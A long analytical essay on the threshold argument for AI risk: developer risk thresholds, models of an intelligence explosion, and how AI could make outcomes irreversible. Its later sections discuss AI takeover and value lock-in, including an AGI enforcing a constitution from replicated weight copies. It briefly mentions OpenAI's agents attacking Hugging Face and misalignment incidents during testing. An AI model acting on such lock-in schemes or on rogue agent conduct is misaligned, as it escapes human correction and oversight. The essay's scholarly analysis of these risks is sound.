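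In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguish capability thresholds, which concern what a system can do, from risk thresholds, which state how much risk is too much. A risk threshold could be, for example, that a system must not raise the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because people ultimately care about harm, but much harder to apply reliably.

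Suppose, for example, that ten groups a year try to build a weapon, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The expected number of successes rises from 0.1 a year to 0.3. If only one group tries, the same model raises it from 0.01 to 0.03, a tenth of the increase. Laboratory tests can help estimate the change from 1% to 3%, but not how many groups will try, and developers have little other evidence. For this reason, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

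Anthropic has since moved some way towards judging risk directly. Version 3.0 of the RSP, adopted in February 2026, puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and more on an overall assessment, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the first model that the company evaluated under it. Under this approach, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in September because incidents during testing had made it less certain, rather than because a model had reached a new level. A system based only on capability thresholds could not have recorded that change. But Anthropic expressed its estimate in words, and a risk threshold in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's sense needs a number.

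The same version dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. Critics objected that Anthropic had abandoned the promise just as it was about to matter, since a company loses the most by pausing when rivals are close behind, which is also when a pledge to pause is most useful. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would not make the world safer, but a threshold that binds a company only when it has a comfortable lead no longer guarantees that anything will happen when a model crosses it.

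OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer.

If AI developers agreed on common limits, they could no longer use competition as an excuse for exceeding them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to go beyond certain levels of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, until they can better understand and monitor AI. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* quotes his call for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity is much easier to measure than the ability to replace an expert, but it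 is less closely connected with harm, because developers cannot tell from a score which dangerous skills a model has. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed safeguards before AI crosses each of a series of thresholds above human intelligence, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports.

### What the crossings mean for the Threshold premise

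Developers can specify capability thresholds, and models cross them, within months in the case of OpenAI's cyber levels. The idea of a threshold is therefore not too vague to use. But developers set these thresholds by convention, so crossing one does not establish that the world has changed in kind. OpenAI defined Critical as the level at which a new kind of danger appears, and a finding that Astra is Critical shows only that the model can do what the definition lists.

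Nobody has yet shown that any of these crossings by itself settled anything about the long-run future. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, and the companies were still revising their safeguards and arguing about limits. This is weaker evidence against the premise than it may seem, because Astra had been out for less than three months and OpenAI had restricted the abilities that made it Critical. If the safeguards work, outsiders will see much the same results whether a threshold is dangerous or harmless.

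The cyber case also gives some reason to expect that people can adapt when a model crosses a capability threshold. Defenders can use the same model as attackers to find flaws, and then repair them. Help Net Security quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, as saying that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in the Firefox browser, although Mythos 5.2 still found roughly twice as many as its predecessor. The advantage depends on defenders getting access first and on people installing the repairs. A new pathogen would be harder to deal with, because protecting people takes longer than patching software.

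The largest restriction of the autumn came from OpenAI's safety standards rather than a capability threshold. OpenAI released Astra after finding it Critical, but held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet those standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now requires a safety review before employees can use a newly trained model, and another before the model reaches the public. How far a developer can trust and contain a model now matters at least as much as what the model can do.

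## Whether crossing one threshold brings the next closer

The Sequence premise holds that reaching one level of capability speeds up the work that leads to the next. This is most plausible for AI research, where the work produces systems that are better at doing the research. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity between February and September 2026, but this short interval does not test the premise, because nothing shows that the first crossing caused the second.

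### From Good's argument to AI 2027

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

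Even if each machine can design a better one, an intelligence explosion does not follow without a further assumption. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs a successor that scores 110. If each later gain is half the one before, the next machines score 115 and 117.5, and none reaches 120. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) criticises Good on this point. It argues that even if AI can do all AI research, an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if research has to wait for something other than intelligence.

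AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, divides Good's single step into stages. First, an automated coder takes over the programming that AI research requires. It speeds up work on an automated researcher, which can also choose experiments and interpret the results. Automated researchers then build superintelligence. In the scenario, the coder arrives in early 2027 and superintelligence around the end of that year. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, appears to have returned to a 2027 forecast in November 2026, since *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists an update from the project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

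The first stage can speed up research only so much. If programming takes 40% of the time in a research project, a coder that works instantly makes the project about 1.7 times as fast, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. The large accelerations in the scenario depend on the automated researcher.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists can express the assumption that Good left out in terms of r, the number of times software capability doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose that AI supplies all the effort, and that doubling the AI systems' capability doubles the research they do per month on the same computers.

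One doubling of capability then takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so the total grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the AI workforce is twice as productive after each doubling, so the time required changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r).

| r | Effort for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time, if the workforce stays constant | Time, if AI supplies the effort | First three doublings with AI |
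|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 4 times | 2 times | 12, 24 and 48 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | The same | 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months |
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 1.59 times | 0.79 times | 12, 9.5 and 7.6 months |

Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. A nuclear chain reaction has a similar critical value, at which each split causes an average of one further split.

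The table also shows the difference between two versions of the Sequence premise. In the weaker version, crossing one threshold makes the next arrive sooner than it otherwise would. This holds even when r is 0.5, because with AI's help a doubling takes twice as long as the last instead of four times as long. In the stronger version, each interval between thresholds is shorter than the last, which requires r to be above 1. Only the stronger version implies that people will have less and less time to learn from each crossing before the next.

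### What the model leaves out

If r stayed at 1.5, the doublings would become so short that an infinite number of them would fit into 58 months. No real process can do this, so the model must fail at some point. The timing matters because AI might change the world before the model fails.

The main omission is computing power for experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a trick that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research computing on final training runs and the rest on experiments. An automated researcher that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for its experiments to finish. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude from limited data that software alone could not cause an explosion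 if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they do not know whether experiments must grow this way. Developers already extrapolate some results from very small models, and better research could improve the extrapolation.

Training time is another constraint. A large training run can take three months or more. With r at 1.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, the seventh doubling would take only three months, so a developer could no longer retrain a model from scratch for each one. Developers could instead keep improving the same model after its initial training, or train more efficiently. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs cheaper. Nobody has shown how much either method could ease the constraint.

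One omitted feedback loop works in the other direction. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computers, which are used to develop better AI. But this loop is much slower than one that runs through software, because chip factories and data centres take years to build.

### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns, meaning that r in the model could be above 1. Davidson and Houlden later guessed, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), that a software intelligence explosion had a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

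Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three fields of AI research. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. A value below 1 means the loop slows down, and only the third interval excludes that.

These estimates are probably too high in one respect. Developers were rapidly adding computing power throughout the period, and some of the gains credited to better algorithms may have depended on it. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the authors who published in each field, which would mislead if neighbouring fields also contributed and grew at a different rate.

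The timing is even less certain than r. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's figures, which imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with their own warning that extra researchers duplicate one another's work. With r unchanged at about 1.4, the tenfold acceleration would take 23 months if doubling the researchers only doubled the rate of progress, and 44 months if it raised the rate by 41%.

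*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) challenges using a single r for returns to research. Tadepalli argues that no number of first-year students could replace a brilliant researcher, so more copies of a mediocre AI may not amount to a better one. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, while improving capability alone spreads the same computers over more and more tasks. Both kinds of return must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

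Tadepalli puts the return on capability at 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and the return on efficiency at 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. He considers the source of the uncertainty, the pace of efficiency progress, the more useful finding. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. But published estimates of that pace differ by a factor of ten. The model also omits the computing power needed for training and experiments, so the 49% figure covers only whether AI labour could sustain the loop if nothing else slowed it.

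### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that this claim rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth, and that such an extraordinary claim needs unusually strong evidence. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, that a process that speeds up in most respects can still be held back by its slowest part, and that physical limits end every period of rapid growth. He also points out that huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, as with chess ratings.

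The objection that ideas get harder to find is correct but does not settle the matter, because r already includes this effect. Even with r at 1.5, each doubling takes 59% more effort than the last. Progress in most fields of science slows unless someone pays for more scientists, but if AI does the research, progress itself increases the supply of researchers.

The chess example depends on the scale used to measure skill. Chess ratings are designed so that a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one at any level, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The relevant measure for the feedback loop is how much research a better system does, which a chess rating cannot show.

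Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1. If this happened only after AI had become a thousand times more productive at research, it would be too late to matter to the threshold argument.

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is the hardest to answer. Davidson and other economists have shown that fast enough automation could in theory overcome the bottleneck created by tasks that AI cannot yet do, but nobody has good data on which tasks those will be. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is also fair, since estimates of r whose intervals include values above and below 1 cannot support a confident prediction of superintelligence. These objections don't refute the weaker version of Sequence, which requires only that AI speed up AI research.

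### Measurements from 2026

Until 2026, most evidence about the feedback loop came from the history of research done by people. AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does.

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code written by AI at Anthropic | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic |
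| Productivity of Anthropic's staff with AI | About 4 times in April 2026, about 12 times in October | Staff estimating their own |
| Anthropic's rate of progress since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, using Anthropic's data |

The 26% comes from an index that Anthropic built from internal records such as Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

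Even an accurate index would measure work rather than progress. If Claude takes over the easiest quarter of the research, people may still produce nearly all the advances. The index could also miss a benefit, because cheap AI labour lets a company run experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the loop was strong enough to sustain itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. By their estimates, raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more research effort, so the loop sustains itself only if each additional point raises a developer's research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clearly measurable benefit. If Anthropic's staff were right that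 they had since become four times as productive, each point had added about 9%. To reach 15% per point, they would have had to become about nine times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, although it seemed to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues agreed that the threshold had not been reached but thought newer systems were probably approaching it. Their paper deserves attention partly because its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark know what happens inside AI companies, but they work for companies that benefit when people believe their research is accelerating.

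Anthropic had also found no sustained doubling of its pace by September. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported a pace close to double. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR put the range at 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. On these figures, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution.

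This is the best evidence so far for the weaker version of Sequence, but it comes from a study of only one company, and outsiders cannot check much of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to verify. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

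The staff estimates are much weaker evidence. METR considered the figure of 12 times very weak evidence because employees gave it with little thought in informal polls. Faster employees also do not speed up a company by the same amount. In the spring, Anthropic argued that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times what it then observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the required gain at about five times. METR has since estimated that overall progress roughly doubled at a self-reported gain of 12 times. Unless that estimate is badly wrong, Anthropic's spring estimate was too reassuring.

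METR's result does not establish the stronger version. When a company first gives its researchers useful AI assistants, work speeds up even if r is below 1, and the gain may level off once everybody uses them. Anthropic's computing power was also growing during the study, but a self-sustaining loop has to accelerate without extra computers or staff. Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and before AI did much research.

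Further acceleration remains quite possible. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the results put Anthropic several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline, and that simply extending the trend left less than a year until AI could fully improve itself. Extending the trend this way assumes that AI will soon do the parts of research that people still do. According to McCandlish, METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

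### Whether the order is fixed

Even a self-sustaining loop would not bring every threshold closer at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. AI can improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making an algorithm faster, without becoming much better at tasks that require slow experiments or human judgement. On 17 November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced tests of six models on Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

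The order in AI 2027 is therefore a forecast about which skills will come first. The automated coder seems likely to precede the automated researcher, because tests quickly show whether code works, while it may take months to learn whether an experiment was the right one to run. There is no similar reason to expect a particular order for thresholds in the rest of the world.

Defensive uses of AI could arrive before the dangerous capabilities they are meant to counter. Nick Bostrom has argued for deliberately pursuing this ordering, which he calls differential technological development. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could direct money and computing power towards safety research, and note that AI might help people reach agreements. A system that could reliably verify that no country was secretly training a prohibited model would make a treaty easier to sign. If such a system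 came before the automated researcher, the same sequence of AI thresholds would be less dangerous.

The feedback loop does not favour such uses by default. It works best where success is quick to measure, which is not the case for a treaty. Outside cybersecurity, defence also tends to require more work in the physical world than attack does. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

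Developers have some control over how much of their research goes to defence. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic called these conservative estimates and added that some safety research depends more on people than on computers.

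## What makes a consequence of AI irreversible

Shorter intervals between capability thresholds matter most if people cannot correct their mistakes afterwards. The Irreversibility premise holds that some consequences of AI cannot be undone. Very few changes are as permanent as death, so the premise depends on what counts as irreversible.

### Impossible, too costly or unwanted

Human extinction is the clearest case, because nobody would be left to reverse it. Other changes last because undoing them would take too much money or effort, or because the people who could undo them prefer not to. A dictator could hold a free election, but the dictatorship continues as long as those with the power to end it want to keep it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill objects to defining lock-in as a state that society cannot escape, because the definition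 excludes such regimes, which he regards as central cases.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. The change must have lasting effects, be impossible to undo or require extreme sacrifices to undo, and create, destroy or impair something that has no functional equivalent. Electricity qualifies because removing it would disrupt health care and trade so badly that a great many people would die. Nuclear weapons also qualify, because people know how to make them.

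Because the definition includes the word "practically", whether a change counts as irreversible depends on when it is judged. A change that nobody has the resources to reverse now may become easy to reverse later, and advanced AI could be the reason.

Publishing the weights (parameters) of a trained model is harder to classify, because the act is irreversible but its effects may not be. The developer cannot recall the copies, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. Defenders can repair software flaws that attackers use the model to find, but nothing can reverse deaths from a new pathogen that someone uses it to make and release. The condition about functional equivalents also applies, since publishing one more model changes little when equally capable ones are already free.

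Economic dependence becomes harder to reverse over time. A company that hands its programming to AI this year could rehire programmers next year, but in twenty years there may be few left to hire. People have depended on electricity for a century, but have still been able to change its fuels, owners and safety rules. Dependence on AI would similarly make it hard to stop using AI, but people could still change whose instructions it follows, unless its owners or the AI itself can use the dependence to block changes.

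Of the irreversible outcomes, a permanent dictatorship relies most on new technology. Dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, the army changed sides, the population rebelled or a foreign power invaded. A permanent one would have to prevent all of these.

### Three levels of transformative AI

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use practical irreversibility to define levels of societal change that AI could cause. The levels differ in how many areas of life the change affects and how extreme it is.

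| Level | Practically irreversible change | Historical comparison | Possible route through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | In one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | In most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Automated decision-making, computers that people operate by talking |
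| Radically transformative | As broad, and extreme enough to change measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks |

None of the levels requires AGI. AI need not pass through them in order, so radical transformation could come without a milder one first as a warning. Wider use of existing systems might be enough to reach the narrow level, although Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that whether surveillance permanently strengthens authoritarian governments depends more on politics than on technology.

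Even the highest level is not enough for the threshold argument, which needs a change that is hard to reverse and also settles something important about the long-run future. By 1900 nobody could have undone industrialisation, but people had yet to decide whether industrial societies would be democracies or dictatorships, and how they would treat their workers. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also count the QWERTY keyboard as locked in, though it matters little.

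### An AI that enforces a constitution

As quoted by Forethought, *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman defines a feature of society as locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Similarly, global value lock-in happens when powerful actors could have adopted many different values before some date, but are very unlikely to adopt any outside a much smaller set after it.

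This definition does not require anything to stay the same. MacAskill's example is a contest between the United States and China for global dominance after superintelligence arrives. The winner's government might change greatly over the following centuries, yet the result could still narrow the range of likely futures. The definition has no sharp boundary, because "notable" and "far fewer" are matters of degree. It also has to refer to how likely different futures actually are, not just to what a forecaster knows. Someone who opens a sealed will becomes less uncertain about who inherits, but opening it does not affect who inherits.

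Their main mechanism uses AGI to enforce a set of rules. MacAskill's version starts with a hegemon, a country, company or alliance that nobody else can resist, which wants to preserve a constitution forever:

1. The hegemon trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, all military and police robots might obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AGI and stop anyone from building robots that are disloyal to it.
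3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that no single disaster destroys them all.
4. As the AGIs in daily use learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

These steps deal with problems that have undone human constitutions, such as mutinous armies and judges who reinterpret the text. MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what they meant. The mechanism can also work without a hegemon. Two countries could enforce a treaty this way if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs obeyed it.

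Keeping the copies intact is the easiest part. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and a computer compares the copies annually and restores any that differ from the majority. The chance that most of them become corrupted in the same year is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 3 million with seven. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, relies on such error correction in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* (2021). He nevertheless considers lock-in one of the weakest points of his case.

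The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but they all share any mistakes in the original. If the AGI misunderstands the constitution, or can be persuaded by a clever argument not to enforce a clause, seven copies are no safer than one.

Checking for drift is harder still. An original from the founding knows nothing of what came later, so it would need a long briefing before ruling on new questions, as Madison would before ruling on satellites. If the original keeps learning, its goals may drift too. The hegemon could brief a fresh copy for each case and delete it afterwards, but whoever writes the briefing then has a good deal of power over the ruling.

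Developers also cannot yet reliably give an AI the goals they intend, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed. If they fail, lock-in could still happen, because an AGI with some other goal could use the same copies and robots to protect that goal.

### Causes of change that technology might remove

The enforced constitution is one of several mechanisms in MacAskill's essay. Karnofsky had earlier asked why no past ruler managed to keep a society as it was. Together they suggest that technology could remove most of the usual causes of change.

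| Past cause of change | What could remove it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Digital minds that do not age, or medicine that stops ageing |
| New generations have different values | Choosing the preferences of AI systems and of children |
| People change their minds | Editing one's own beliefs so that no evidence can alter them |
| Rulers make mistakes or miss what is happening | Better forecasting and monitoring |
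| Droughts, floods and epidemics | Prediction and control of natural hazards |
| New technology upsets the balance of power | Technological maturity, when society has discovered nearly everything it can |
| Rivals attack | One dominant power, or defence that is always much easier than attack |

Forethought illustrates the first row by imagining that Stalin uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Choosing subjects' preferences could be more effective than terror, because a ruler need not watch people who sincerely approve of the regime. It could also make values permanent without a dictator. If moral progress depends on each generation questioning the last, well-meaning parents who choose their children's values may end that progress.

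If star systems are easy to defend, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that the energy the Sun gives off in minutes or hours would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Space settlement could therefore begin soon after an intelligence explosion.

Having several mechanisms makes the case look stronger than it is, because most of them depend on AGI and very rapid technological progress and would fail together without these.

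Karnofsky thinks military competition is the cause of change most likely to survive. But he points out that competition could make the future predictable, if the most aggressive and hardest-working digital beings end up filling most of the galaxy. He contrasts this future with one in which governments lock in whatever they choose and one that stays open. He argues that if events this century decide which of the three happens, this may be the most important century even if the future stays open.

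He also argues that an open society keeps getting new chances to lock itself in, while rulers who want lock-in could make it permanent within a few years. This counts against his claim about the open future. That future would be settled only until a later generation closed it, unless people built lasting protections for openness, which would themselves be a kind of lock-in.

### Lock-in escape velocity

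A government could start entrenching itself before it had the technology for permanent rule. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill imagines a world government that can expect to stay in power for ten years. It uses those years to secure another twenty, and uses the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be achievable.

Suppose the government has a 5% chance of losing power in each period. If every period lasts ten years, its chance of surviving for a thousand years is about 0.6%. If the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the last, it has a 36% chance of surviving twenty periods, which add up to more than ten million years. It would still fall eventually, because the risk remains 5% in every period. If the risk also halves from one period to the next, the government has about a 90% chance of never falling.

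Permanent rule requires the risk of losing power to keep falling. Roman emperors and Chinese dynasties also used their time in power to prepare to keep it, but all of them eventually fell. Under the escape velocity argument, lock-in could begin earlier, but it would still depend on later technology to remove the causes of change.

MacAskill gives several reasons to expect rulers to try. An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into dominance, and the dangers it created would give governments a reason to build systems of surveillance and control. Longer lives would give rulers more years of power to protect. Many past leaders had the same motive. In the Albigensian Crusade, for example, Pope Innocent III set out to eradicate the Cathars, and about 200,000 of them died.

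### How much this century might settle

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. If V is the value of the long-run future and C is the course of events this century, the law of total variance gives

Var(V) = E[Var(V | C)] + Var(E[V | C]).

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that remains after the century ends. The second is how much the average future varies depending on how the century goes. On MacAskill's estimate, the second term is about a third of the total.

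Suppose that three coin tosses decide the value of the future, and each adds 20 points if the coin lands heads. Each toss has a variance of 100, so the total variance is 300. If one toss happens this century, the expected value changes from 30 to 40 after heads or 20 after tails. The variance of those two expected values is 100, and the two remaining tosses have a variance of 200, so the variance has fallen by a third. The standard deviation, which is measured in points like the value itself, falls only from 17.3 to 14.1, or 18%.

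The expected remaining variance would also be 200 if there were a one-in-three chance that all three tosses took place this century and a two-in-three chance that none did. MacAskill's figure is therefore consistent with either a certain but partial narrowing or a one-in-three chance of complete lock-in. He gives the figure as his own view, without deriving it. He attributes most of the fall in variance to causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity, so by his estimate those two would remove less than a sixth of today's variance.

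If a turning point has to largely settle how the long-run future goes, a third of the variance is too little to make this century one by itself. A third would still be extraordinary, because if civilisation lasts another million years and every century settles an equal share, each one accounts for 0.01%. Variance also doesn't measure how much people can influence the outcome, since a coin toss settles something without anyone choosing the result.

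### Whether effects wash out

According to the wash-out objection, a familiar challenge to longtermism, the effects of present actions fade as later events overwhelm them. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on the very long-run future. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models a version of the objection in which far-future effects are so hard to predict that the value of an action depends mainly on near-term considerations. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, look for lasting effects by asking whether people can influence which persistent state, such as extinction, the world ends up in.

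The objection depends on how likely later events are to cancel an effect. If the chance is 10% per century, the effect lasts a thousand years on average. If the chance is 0.01%, it lasts a million years on average. History suggests the chance is high, since few political arrangements have survived for even a thousand years.

Some people accept the objection but make an exception for extinction. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill replies that this exception gives them no reason to think an AI takeover would be bad in the long term, because the AIs would probably build their own civilisation. Anyone who thinks that civilisation would be worse than a human one is already comparing two inhabited futures, and has no obvious reason to refuse other comparisons, such as between American and Chinese dominance. The reply exposes an inconsistency but does not show that any effect will last.

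MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. Constant change in the past therefore does not rule out a settled future.

The comparison does not show that the wheel is stopping now, because a gambler can watch a wheel slow down, whereas METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. MacAskill expects this acceleration to make the wheel stop sooner, because society would make most of the important discoveries within years or decades. A reader's comment on his summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* (2025), argues more generally that technological, economic and demographic change cause much of the change in values and institutions, so values and institutions will change more slowly once those three slow down.

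For civilisation to settle into a lasting state this century, an intelligence explosion would have to happen and discoveries would have to run out soon afterwards. In the summary, MacAskill puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. He also cites forecasts of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100, but these don't cover when discoveries will run out, and nobody knows how much remains to be discovered. Social change would also have to slow once technology did. That isn't certain either, since Christianity spread through the Roman Empire without any great technological change behind it. MacAskill has shown that civilisation could settle in this way this century, which is enough to answer someone who thinks lasting effects are impossible.

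### Rot, rivals and markets

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could keep values stable, even with immortal machines. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he observes that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely and still change their values, and that software consistently degrades even though it never dies. He argues that a power would need something like a sudden leap by one AI far beyond everyone else to take over the world and hold it, which he considers unlikely.

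In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson explains the decay. People adapt software haphazardly to new hardware and new users, its parts become entangled, and each further change becomes harder until somebody replaces the whole system. Legal codes similarly grow more complex. He also cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged.

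Software rots when it has to keep working in a changing world, not when it is merely stored. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest during the years of rapid change, when an enforced constitution would have to adapt constantly, and weakest after technological maturity. If lock-in has to begin during an intelligence explosion, it begins when rot is most likely. However, premodern states usually had neighbours ready to replace them. A world government would have none, so it might survive in decay for a very long time.

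Hanson also warns that attempts to prevent lock-in could cause it, because an authority strong enough to limit competition between nations would be well placed to entrench itself.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) object that MacAskill and others underrate how well markets and democracy correct mistakes. They compare such fears to Marx's, who identified real problems in early industrial capitalism but did not foresee that wages would rise and political power would spread. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel began with enormous advantages, but neither dominates its market today. Similarly, Goldstein and Salib expect trade, new inventions and antitrust law to weaken the control of whoever claims the resources of space first.

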